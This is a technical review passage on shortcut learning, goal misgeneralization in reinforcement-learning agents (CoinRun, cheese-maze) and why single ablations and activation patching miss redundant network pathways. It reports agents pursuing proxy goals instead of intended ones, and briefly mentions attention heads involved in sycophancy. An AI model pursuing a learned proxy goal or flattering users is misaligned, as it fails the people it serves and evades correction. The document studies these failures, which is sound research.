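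Gradient starvation slows learning of the second cue but may not stop it, and the pathway for that cue may have grown considerably before the first pathway dominates. Whether the network ends up using both cues therefore depends on how quickly it learns each one.

### Which cue comes first

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran an early test with equally reliable cues. Their images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and textures. In some training sets, two of these features matched perfectly (every triangle was red, for example), so either one was enough to give the label. After training two standard image networks, they measured how easily each feature could be read from the activations. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two matched, and shape was easier than texture. Untrained networks showed the same ranking. In one network,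 training on matched colour and shape made shape harder to read from two layers than it had been before training.

An untrained network therefore already passes on some features better than others, and training can widen the gap. But these results concern what networks encode, and a weakly encoded feature can still have a full effect on the output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this by training a network to report two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned to report both perfectly, so it used both, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

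The order of learning explains part of this dominance. When the researchers taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard feature through many different combinations of its inputs, so measuring only the finished feature misses some of the computation. The gap vanished when they taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. A search for a second pathway could therefore miss it, because the strongest signals in a network may belong to the easy cue even if the output depends just as much on the hard one.

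If the two cues disagree in some training examples, it can be harder for the shortcut to dominate early training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed a simplified model in which the intended cue has strength βc, the shortcut has strength βs, and the two agree in a share α of the training examples. The shortcut dominates early training if βs(2α − 1) > βc. If the cues always agree, as the coin and the wall did, the shortcut only has to be stronger than the intended cue. If they agree three quarters of the time, it has to be more than twice as strong.

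### A proof that the shortcut can win

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) mathematically analyzes how a small network with one hidden layer learns two competing cues, from the start of training to the end. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. This rule, called XOR, is fairly hard to learn because neither number alone carries any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

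At first, the parts of the weights that follow the shortcut and the parts that follow XOR both grow by a roughly constant factor at each step. The initial push toward the shortcut is about √d times larger, so the network soon gives whatever answer the shortcut implies. Its growing confidence then exponentially suppresses the growth of the XOR part, which is starvation again. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, this suppression lasts as long as the network would have needed to learn XOR without a shortcut. By then, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to 0% on examples where it is wrong.

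The proof does not cover a fixed λ, but a simplified version with a single hidden unit shows what probably happens. The shortcut stops growing when the score it contributes reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), because beyond that point the confident mistakes outweigh the gains. Those mistakes also keep training the XOR part, which grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when the cues disagree in 10% of examples and 0.09 when they disagree in 1%, and it tends to zero as λ does. In simulations with λ large enough, the examples where the cues disagreed led some hidden units to learn XOR, while others continued to follow the shortcut.

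XOR is much harder to learn than a single input, and a network with one hidden layer is far simpler than a modern one. The result shows that starvation can determine the outcome, but not how often it does.

### Cues that a network has learned but barely uses

A network that follows a shortcut in its answers may still have learned the other cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. They trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds on versions where the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then measured accuracy on the one of the four combinations of bird and background where each network was least accurate, and repeated the measurement with plain grey backgrounds.

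| Background matches bird in training | Worst accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

In the last row, the two cues always agreed in training. The bird alone was enough for the network to answer correctly, but a conflicting background often overrode it. The network got 94% right with the background removed, almost the same as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%), but only 38.4% right on its hardest combination of bird and background. The 38.4% alone would wrongly suggest that it recognized backgrounds instead of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which resembles Sum with a heavier weight on the background.

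These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they could probably recognize birds before they saw Waterbirds. The researchers therefore also used images with an easy cue in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder cue in the bottom half, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst combination of conflicting halves.

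Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced each network's final layer, froze the other layers, and trained the new one on a small set of images in which the two halves were independent. With the digits and the clothing, the new layer classified accurately by the bottom half, so the frozen layers must have encoded it. With the cars and trucks, this worked poorly if the halves had always agreed in training, but well if they had disagreed in 1% of the images. Where retraining worked, the original network had encoded the harder cue, but its final layer gave the cue too little weight to change the answer. Retraining the final layer makes a new policy, though, so the new layer's accuracy does not show that the old policy used the cue.

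Kirichenko and colleagues warn that blacking out the top half instead could lead the network to treat the missing digit as a 1, because a black square, like a 1, has few white pixels. The same problem can affect any experiment that replaces a cue with something blank.

Last-layer retraining also has limits. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) applied it to images of digits and photographs whose cues had always agreed in training. Accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% that a network reached without the shortcut. But the shortcut network could tell broad categories such as vehicles and animals apart 96.83% of the time, compared with 98.30% for the other network. It seems to have learned the harder cue only well enough for easy distinctions. Noise also affects which cues a network learns. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training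 learns the intended cue only if that cue is much less noisy than the shortcut, which is not the case when both predict the label perfectly.

The standard example of a network that ignores a cue is one trained on images that pair a car or truck with a digit. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that replacing the photograph of the vehicle never changed the answer, even with larger networks, adversarial training or ensembles. But the 2026 paper also reports that when such networks were reduced to their top-ranked components, they did respond to the photographs. The full networks therefore contain components that respond to the photographs, even though they ignore the photographs by the removal test. Keeping only some components changes the network, so this result does not show that the photograph had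 any effect on the original network's output.

### Two sets of units

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how a network stores two cues when it learns both. They used artificial tasks in which each cue was a yes-or-no function of its own group of inputs. In one task, the shortcut depended on four inputs and the intended cue on ten, and the two cues agreed in 90% of cases. During training, the hidden units split into two groups. One group put most of its weight on the shortcut's inputs almost from the start and kept it there, while the other developed weights on the intended cue's inputs later. The network eventually learned the intended cue perfectly even when the cues agreed 99% of the time, provided that training continued with fresh examples.

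The network kept the shortcut after that, although it would have been just as accurate without it, since the intended cue matches the label in every example. The shortcut's units and the final-layer weights that carried their signal to the output both survived, especially when the two cues nearly always agreed. The researchers argue that last-layer retraining helps mainly by shrinking these weights. In this setting, then, training leaves two separate pathways to the same answer, which makes it hard to interpret the effect of removing only one.

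A theory that treats learning as compression explains why a network switches from one cue to another, but not why it still partly relies on the first. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares a network to someone who has to send the training labels in as few bits as possible, using a rule and a list of corrections to it. A simple rule takes few bits to state but may need many corrections, so a complex rule makes the whole message shorter only once there is enough data. Suppose, for illustration, that the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state and needs no corrections. If the simple rule is wrong in 10% of examples, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter message after about 2,100 examples. If the simple rule is wrong in 1%, this takes about 12,400 examples. If the simple rule is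 never wrong, it gives the shorter message however much data there is.

Kasetty and colleagues found that, on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved between cues in the same order as the best compressors. An ideal compressor would drop the simple rule as soon as the complex one explained everything, because encoding a second rule takes extra bits and saves none. But the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained kept both rules. Compression may therefore be better at predicting which cue a network's answers follow than how many pathways the network has.

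### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained some CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level, and others with the coin at a random place in some levels. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed it. Similarly, the classifiers learned the harder cue when 1% of the images had conflicting halves.

In a less encouraging maze experiment from the same work, agents trained with cheese always in the top-right corner still went there after the cheese had moved. Other groups trained with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and each group had a larger region than the last. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because the corner was still close enough to the cheese to earn them most of the reward.

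*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal version of this explanation. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and following the proxy earns less than the best possible reward in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce the proxy policy.

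The researchers propose choosing levels by regret, the gap between what the policy earns and what the best policy would earn. If an agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so training shifts to those mazes. They prove that a policy within ε of the best on this criterion is also within ε of the best reward after deployment. In their experiments, regret-based training produced fewer agents that pursued the proxy, though it did not always prevent this behavior. These theorems describe which policies training allows, but not which of those policies gradient descent will find or whether it will contain one pathway or two.

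Some proxies are not redundant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. The agent needs a key to open a chest, so a key cannot substitute for a chest the way the wall can substitute for the coin.

Two parts of one agent can also follow different cues. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values near the end of a level whether or not the coin was in view. When the end wall was passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it. The critic seems to have learned "get to the wall" and the actor "go right", although both trained on the same levels.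 The actor's cue is the one that predicts where the agent will go.

### The line that shows in two channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closest to testing many agents on two cues that were each enough. A yellow line on a black background appears identically in the image's red and green channels and not at all in the blue one. An agent can find every line in training by reading either the red or the green channel, so the two signals have the same relation as T and P, though the designers intended neither in particular.

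Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. It then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task with small 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, again varying only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects. An agent on its way to one object also ran over an invisible one about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

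When agents chose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, and the researchers infer that these agents had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the green line over the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem over the red line, which makes sense if they were looking for green, since yellow contains green and red does not. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), so the channels account for much of the apparent colour preference, but not all of it. One agent liked green lines best, then red lines, then yellow gems, which suggests that shape also mattered to it.

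If the researchers are right, the same training procedure led to competition in some seeds, where agents relied mainly on one channel, and co-learning in others, where agents used both. But the test records only which object the agent reaches first, so it cannot establish what is inside the network.

An agent that prefers green may still have a red pathway that is overridden whenever green is also present. Showing the agent a red line on its own would be a better test for such a pathway, and the results include a hint. The agents that preferred the red line did somewhat worse at the mazes in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the agent's own icon may be responsible.

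A lack of preference also has several possible explanations. The agent might have a separate detector for each channel, have a single detector that adds the channels together, or go to whichever line is nearer. Any of these could give about 50% over 1,000 mazes. Even if the agent finds each line on its own, a single unit that computes "red or green" would respond just as two separate pathways do. Only an experiment inside the network could distinguish the single unit from the two pathways.

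### Eleven channels for the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, the agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It had 3.5 million weights, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 area. Eleven of the network's channels at one layer tracked the cheese, and replacing their values often changed the agent's most likely move.

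Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze. To try to steer the agent, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often headed for the matching place as if the cheese were there. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the direct path to the target. Over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit, +1.0, to all eleven channels. The edits account for only part of either score, because the unedited network already had some chance of walking to each square.

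Adding ten more channels thus gained only about 0.05. A single channel had much of the whole set's effect on the agent, as we would expect if the channels carried overlapping copies of the same signal. The real cheese still steered the agent better, so the researchers had not found everything that tracks the cheese.

Another measurement was less clear-cut. Across 30 mazes, the researchers replaced the channels' values one channel at a time and averaged the change in action probabilities. The change was 1.26% when the replacement values came from mazes with the cheese in random places and 0.88% when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place, so most of it did not depend on the cheese's position. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The researchers accept that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked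 only the cheese, and suspect they had picked channels with larger effects in general.

All eleven channels encode the position of the cheese. A policy that pursued only the cheese could have the same redundancy, so these channels are not evidence of a second pathway that reads the corner. The agent's behaviour does suggest that something in the network draws it to the corner, but nobody has located it.

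The researchers came closest with a "top-right vector". They changed a maze so that its path reached further into the corner, and recorded the difference this made to the activations. Adding that difference in other runs made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, although we would expect it to if the vector captured the corner's whole pull. Either the corner has more than one pathway too, or the vector captures something narrower, such as the open path. Subtracting a similar vector for the cheese made the agent ignore the cheese, but adding it did nothing. So we know this network pursues two goals, but not whether its wiring is Parallel, Backup or Sum.

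Newer work on agents' internals has mostly addressed other questions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban builds a plan in channels that represent the boxes' future moves. It criticizes earlier studies, including the maze work, for identifying what a network encodes without explaining the algorithm that uses it. Arghal and colleagues looked for goals and beliefs inside language-model agents because behaviour alone can mislead. An agent that walks to the wrong square may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and a false belief about its location. Neither study sets up two cues that are each enough to determine the action and traces the effects of both.

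### Colour and shape as a sum

Brown and Young offer the best evidence that agents divide their learning between cues, although it is behavioural. Their maze agents trained on a single kind of object, such as a red cross, so colour and shape always went together. Copies of the agents then trained on a second object. Features of the first object continued to attract the agents after this second stage, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents gave it more weight and learned less about the new one.

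A simple model reproduces this. The agent's attraction to an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the sum reaches 1, when the object is attractive enough. Suppose every feature starts at 0 and is equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to ½ each. If the next object is a red cross, red already supplies ½, so red and cross split the remaining ½, which leaves red at ¾ and cross at ¼. If the first object had been a black diamond, cross would have ended at ½. As in the classifiers, the shared feature reduces how much the agent learns about the new one, but here learning stops because the object is attractive enough.

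The model also implies that an agent trained on one object learns both its colour and its shape, with a larger share for whichever is easier to learn, so its policy is like Sum. Across 298 agents, the full version of the model, which allows for differences between features, predicted choices between objects better than the alternatives. One alternative included extra terms for pairs of features but left out the effect that training on one feature can have on the value of another, so the comparison does not show whether pairs matter.

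Even a perfect fit would describe only the agents' choices, and a network could make the same choices by adding up colour and shape in one place or by carrying each along its own pathway and combining them at the end. It could also have other pathways that it never uses when choosing between two objects. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and the yellow-line experiment suggests that another seed could have given a different mixture.

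## Why do single ablations miss redundant pathways, and what finds them?

The experiments on trained agents mostly recorded behaviour, so they didn't establish whether one pathway or two produced it. To find out, researchers have to intervene inside the network. They usually remove one component at a time and keep the ones whose removal changes the output. This procedure discards both of two redundant pathways, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

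### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is a more careful form of ablation. The researcher replaces a component's value with its value on a different input, instead of setting it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the respect of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
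2. Run the network on one input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other input, but overwrite one component with its saved value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved, here between "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

A component that changes the answer when patched must handle something that differs between the two inputs. Patching preserves what the inputs share, such as being in English and asking where a landmark is, whereas zeroing a component removes everything it carries. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), zeroing twelve selected neurons in a small language model cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their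 values hardly varied from question to question, so the model needed the neurons even though they apparently carried no information about the particular city.

Researchers call an input "clean" if it produces the behaviour under study and "corrupted" if it doesn't. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the usual reading that a component is necessary if noising it breaks the behaviour and sufficient if denoising it restores the behaviour.

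For the toy policies, the coin and the wall are both to the right in the clean level (T = P = 1), and neither is in the corrupted level (T = P = 0). Joint and Sum need internal units for patching, so let A = T and B = P in both. The table shows R after each patch. We noise the clean level, where R starts at 1, and denoise the corrupted level, where R starts at 0.

| Policy | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B |
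|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Backup, gate reads T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup, gate reads A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Parallel, noising A or B alone does nothing because the other unit is still 1 and keeps the agent going right. Denoising either one in the corrupted level is enough to send the agent right, so denoising finds both units and noising finds neither. In Joint, the agent goes right only when both units are 1, so noising either one stops it and denoising only one has no effect. Noising one unit at a time therefore finds "and" structure but misses "or" structure, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods find the units in Sum.

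In Backup, patching misses the wall pathway in both directions. B is 0 in both the clean and corrupted levels, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing. Patching can only detect a component whose activation differs between the two runs.

Denoising can also make a single late component look like the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" forward, and a neuron then combines it with "Peace". Noising any part of the chain breaks the completion, but the neuron is the only part that restores it when denoised, because in the clean run it had already received both inputs. A component that restores the behaviour may therefore be where pathways meet, so finding one doesn't show how many pathways there are.

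### Mueller's argument

Automated methods have the same weakness. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. ACDC tests a network's connections one at a time and permanently deletes any that make little difference. On a toy network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which equals "x or y" when the inputs are 0 or 1, ACDC found only one of the two inputs. It deletes whichever input it tests first, because the other is enough to produce the output, and then it has to keep the other. Of two rival methods, one found a single input along with several irrelevant nodes, and the other found neither input.

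Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this bias runs through interpretability research. Most causal methods change one component and look for a change in the output, so they test for counterfactual dependence and have the same trouble as Lewis's theory when two rocks hit a window at once. Such cases are probably more common in neural networks than with rocks, because all the neurons in a layer act at the same time and some of them probably do similar things. Researchers can also prune large models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without much loss of performance, which suggests a lot of duplication. If so, single ablations miss causes, and we don't know how many or what kinds.

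Single ablations also underestimate neurons that are only partly redundant. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to a signal, and the next layer caps the signal at 4. Removing either neuron lowers it from 4 to 3, and removing both lowers it to 0. Each neuron could supply three quarters of the signal by itself, but removing it alone lowers the signal by only a quarter.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller replies that the missed components may not be random. Networks may encode some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, and ablation studies would then systematically miss those kinds. This reply seems strong when the two cues are a target and its proxy. Qiu and colleagues' networks kept a separate group of units for the shortcut after learning the intended cue, an arrangement that single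 ablations could miss.

The other objection is that overdetermination is a problem for yes-or-no causes, whereas effects in networks come in degrees. Mueller replies that overlapping causes still have misleadingly small individual effects, and that researchers usually apply a cut-off, which makes the results yes-or-no again. A 30% cut-off would exclude both neurons in the example above from the circuit. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but a researcher who reported every effect without a cut-off would notice the two neurons. A continuous measurement misses a pathway only when the redundancy is complete, as in Parallel.

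Researchers had already found backup components in language models, which stay inactive until another component fails. But Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown complete redundancy in a large language model, where a group of components produces the same effect whether some or all of them are active. Mueller writes that when several components push a network towards the same output, their effects usually add, so researchers can measure each one's effect.

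### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by removing them when they are active and injecting high activations when they are not. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a systematic version of this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They treat a network as a graph whose edges carry each sender's output to a receiver, and define three kinds of gate by how a receiver B combines its senders A₁, A₂ and so on.

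- In an AND gate, B = A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ …, so B affects the output only if every sender is present.
- In an OR gate, B = A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …, so any one sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, B = A₁ + A₂ + …, so each sender makes its own contribution.

Joint, Parallel and Sum are the simplest examples. Chen and colleagues prove that noising and denoising both recover every edge of an ADDER gate, but only noising does so for an AND gate and only denoising for an OR gate. When a gate can't be fully recovered, a greedy search such as ACDC keeps one of its edges. Methods that estimate every edge's effect from gradients are faster but miss all of its edges. In the toy formula above, the slope is zero when both inputs are 1, so a small change in either input has no effect on the output.

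Searching for small circuits makes redundant pathways even easier to miss, because the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one edge from each OR gate. Searching instead for the smallest set of edges whose removal destroys the behaviour finds these pathways, since that set must include every edge of each OR gate, though only one from each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues separate the gates by running an existing discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the two lists of edges. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They give both lists the same number of edges because a large difference in length can produce wrong labels. If the noising list were much longer, for example, it would include some ADDER edges that the denoising list left out, and the method would label these AND.

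They tested the labels on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one edge of an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. Circuits built from both directions were also more complete, in that deleting them damaged the model more than deleting noising-only circuits of the same size.

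The combined method also gave more consistent circuits across random seeds. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. With 5,000-edge circuits for the Mary-and-John task, pairs of noising-only circuits from ACDC differed on about 127 more edges than pairs of combined circuits did. We would expect this if the search order determines which edge of an OR gate survives.

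The measured proportions of the gates depend heavily on the method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and EdgePruning gave far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also gave few AND edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the methods select edges, since a method that favours edges with large individual effects will drop those that share an effect. So we can't use these figures to estimate what fraction of GPT-2's wiring is redundant. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output under every method, which supports Mueller's remark that effects usually add.

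### Does this answer Mueller's concession?

Chen and colleagues partly answer this question. They found edges in GPT-2 small that have little effect when removed one at a time but a large effect when restored one at a time. This doesn't establish that the edges all operate at the same time, because unit A in a Backup policy whose gate reads A would also pass both tests. Holding B at its recorded value, as in the earlier experiment, would distinguish that policy from Parallel.

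The OR edges also nearly always came from components with the same function. For example, several attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, all match repeated text and feed a single later head. This is redundancy in how the network carries one signal. An OR gate could show that a network tracks both a target and a proxy only if its senders carried different cues.

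Results on other models are similarly ambiguous. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that ablating single heads became less informative as training progressed. By the end, no single head in the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models met the researchers' criterion for the ability to copy text. The smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroyed the ability grew from one or two in small or early models to three in large or late ones. This is evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't settle whether the heads are overdetermining causes or backups.

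*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found something closer to a sum with a threshold, where the heads' effects add up and the answer changes only when the total is large enough. In one model that takes images and text, removing 21 heads together changed some of the answers, and for 85.5% of those answers no single head's removal was enough. Removing one head still shrank the answer's lead over its rival by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so a continuous measure such as this lead could detect the heads individually.

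Yavuz's main experiment used questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The models answered "Scar". Yavuz then replaced the values of twelve neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the answer became "Simba". Across three small models, replacing twelve neurons' values this way changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change it.

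The new answer, "Simba", has two sufficient causes, so this looks like overdetermination, but the original answer needed both groups left alone, as in Joint. The neurons' effects mostly added up, although a group's effect was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Separate groups were also more common when the original answer's lead was small (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was large), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. A small lead is easy to overturn in several ways, even if every neuron makes its own separate contribution.

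Finding two separate circuits that can each do the task is also not enough to show that the model uses them redundantly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges. Each got every example of the Mary-and-John task right with all other edges set to zero. If the intact network had used them like the two units in Parallel, the other circuit could still have done the task after one was removed. But removing either one cut accuracy to about 46%, which is no better than guessing between the two names. The circuits work in isolation, which is not how the model normally runs, and the search favoured circuits whose removal damages the task.

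Some papers also use "redundant" for the opposite pattern, in which removing both units does less damage than the two separate removals added together. Joint shows this pattern (1 against 1 + 1), while in Parallel removing both does more damage than the sum (1 against 0 + 0). *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) calls two heads involved in sycophancy "strongly redundant" because removing both changed the output by 0.004, while their separate effects summed to 0.019. At least one head must then have had a larger effect alone than the pair had together, so removing one partly undid the damage from removing the other, which would not happen if the heads were interchangeable pathways.

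Similarly, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing pairs of features from a biology model produced 74% of the sum of their individual effects, and removing triples produced 59%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that removing ten components of a language model together did much more than removing any one, but less than the sum of their individual effects. The components in these studies overlap, but each has an effect when removed alone, so single ablations don't miss them.

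### The cost of testing every subset

Removing components in groups can reveal redundant pathways, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. But GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. Its computational graph has about 32,500 edges, which make more than 500 million pairs.

Narrowing the candidates first can also miss redundant neurons. Yavuz chose the twelve neurons by their individual effects, either measured directly or estimated from gradients. A neuron with a perfect substitute would score zero both ways and be left out of the group.

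Denoising is the shortcut that needs the least compute, at one run per component. It reveals every member of an OR gate if the members differ between the clean and corrupted runs. Combining it with noising roughly doubles the compute.

Greedy deletion needs about n tests for n components, or up to about n² if it retests the remaining components until each one looks essential. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that even the longer version can stop too early. In their example, the output combines the units with XOR, and the correct output is the value of an input x₂. The algorithm can stop with three units, one holding x₂ and two holding another input, x₁. Removing any one of them breaks the output, so all three look essential. But the two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing both leaves the correct answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy deletion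 avoids this error if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Even then, it would keep only one of the two pathways in Parallel.

The same researchers also use blocking sets, which suit redundancy better. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the behaviour whatever else remains. In Parallel, neither A nor B is a blocking set alone, but the pair is. The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, and so on, and skips any group that contains one it has already found. It is meant to find the smallest possible circuit, but if two components form a blocking set and neither does so alone, they are also a redundant pair. In experiments on small image classifiers, the researchers stopped at sets of three.

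The search is much easier if researchers already know one pathway. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove the known components and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small after removing three. They prove that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed group, including those involving several removed components at once. The method is designed for backups. In Parallel, noising reveals neither pathway, so researchers would have to denoise first to find a starting point.

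A simpler version is to delete the entire circuit and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the concept of animacy in four models, and the second search found almost nothing. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more edges, or one that would show up only with different data or a different objective.

Researchers can also remove a feature from all the units that carry it at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit for a grammatical feature barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the feature over many units. The paper recommends ablating a direction, a particular combination of activations, instead of a unit. This works well for several copies of one cue but can fail to separate two cues. If A always equals B in training, a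 direction fitted to the training data may weight both equally. Removing it would silence both pathways, and we could not tell which cue the agent used.

### When the interventions are on cues

Researchers developed these methods for internal components. When we intervene on the coin and the wall instead, the number of combinations is no longer a problem, because two on-off cues give only four inputs. The difficulty is knowing which cues to test, as the yellow-line experiment suggests.

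Erasing the coin from the screen removes it from every internal copy at once, so encoding the coin in eleven channels can't mask the network's use of it. A wall pathway still can, because the network can act on the wall when the coin is gone. Ablations inside the network can miss the use of a cue even without a second cue, because removing one copy leaves the others intact. An internal OR gate may therefore combine copies of a single cue, so it does not by itself show that a policy tracks two.

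Patching combines the two kinds of intervention by changing an input and then following the change through the network. The result depends on which cues the corrupted input changes. If we erase only the coin, Parallel still goes right, so there is no change in behaviour to trace. We have to remove both cues to change the behaviour, but patching then finds every part of the network that handles either cue, without showing which cue each part handles.

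We can find both pathways using levels with one cue. We run the network on a level with only the coin to the right, then copy each unit's activation separately into a run with neither cue. In Parallel, only copying A sends the agent right. If the first level has only the wall to the right, only copying B does, so A carries the coin signal and B carries the wall signal. The same procedure finds both pathways in Backup, because B switches on when the wall is present without the coin. We can tell the two policies apart by checking B when both cues are present, where it is 1 in Parallel and 0 in Backup. For Joint, we instead copy activations from one-cue levels into a run with both cues.

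These experiments all put the network in situations that never occurred in training, where the coin and the wall always went together. In Parallel, even patching between two ordinary training levels does this, because it sets A and B to different values. An unusual response might therefore come from the unfamiliar situation rather than the pathway under test.

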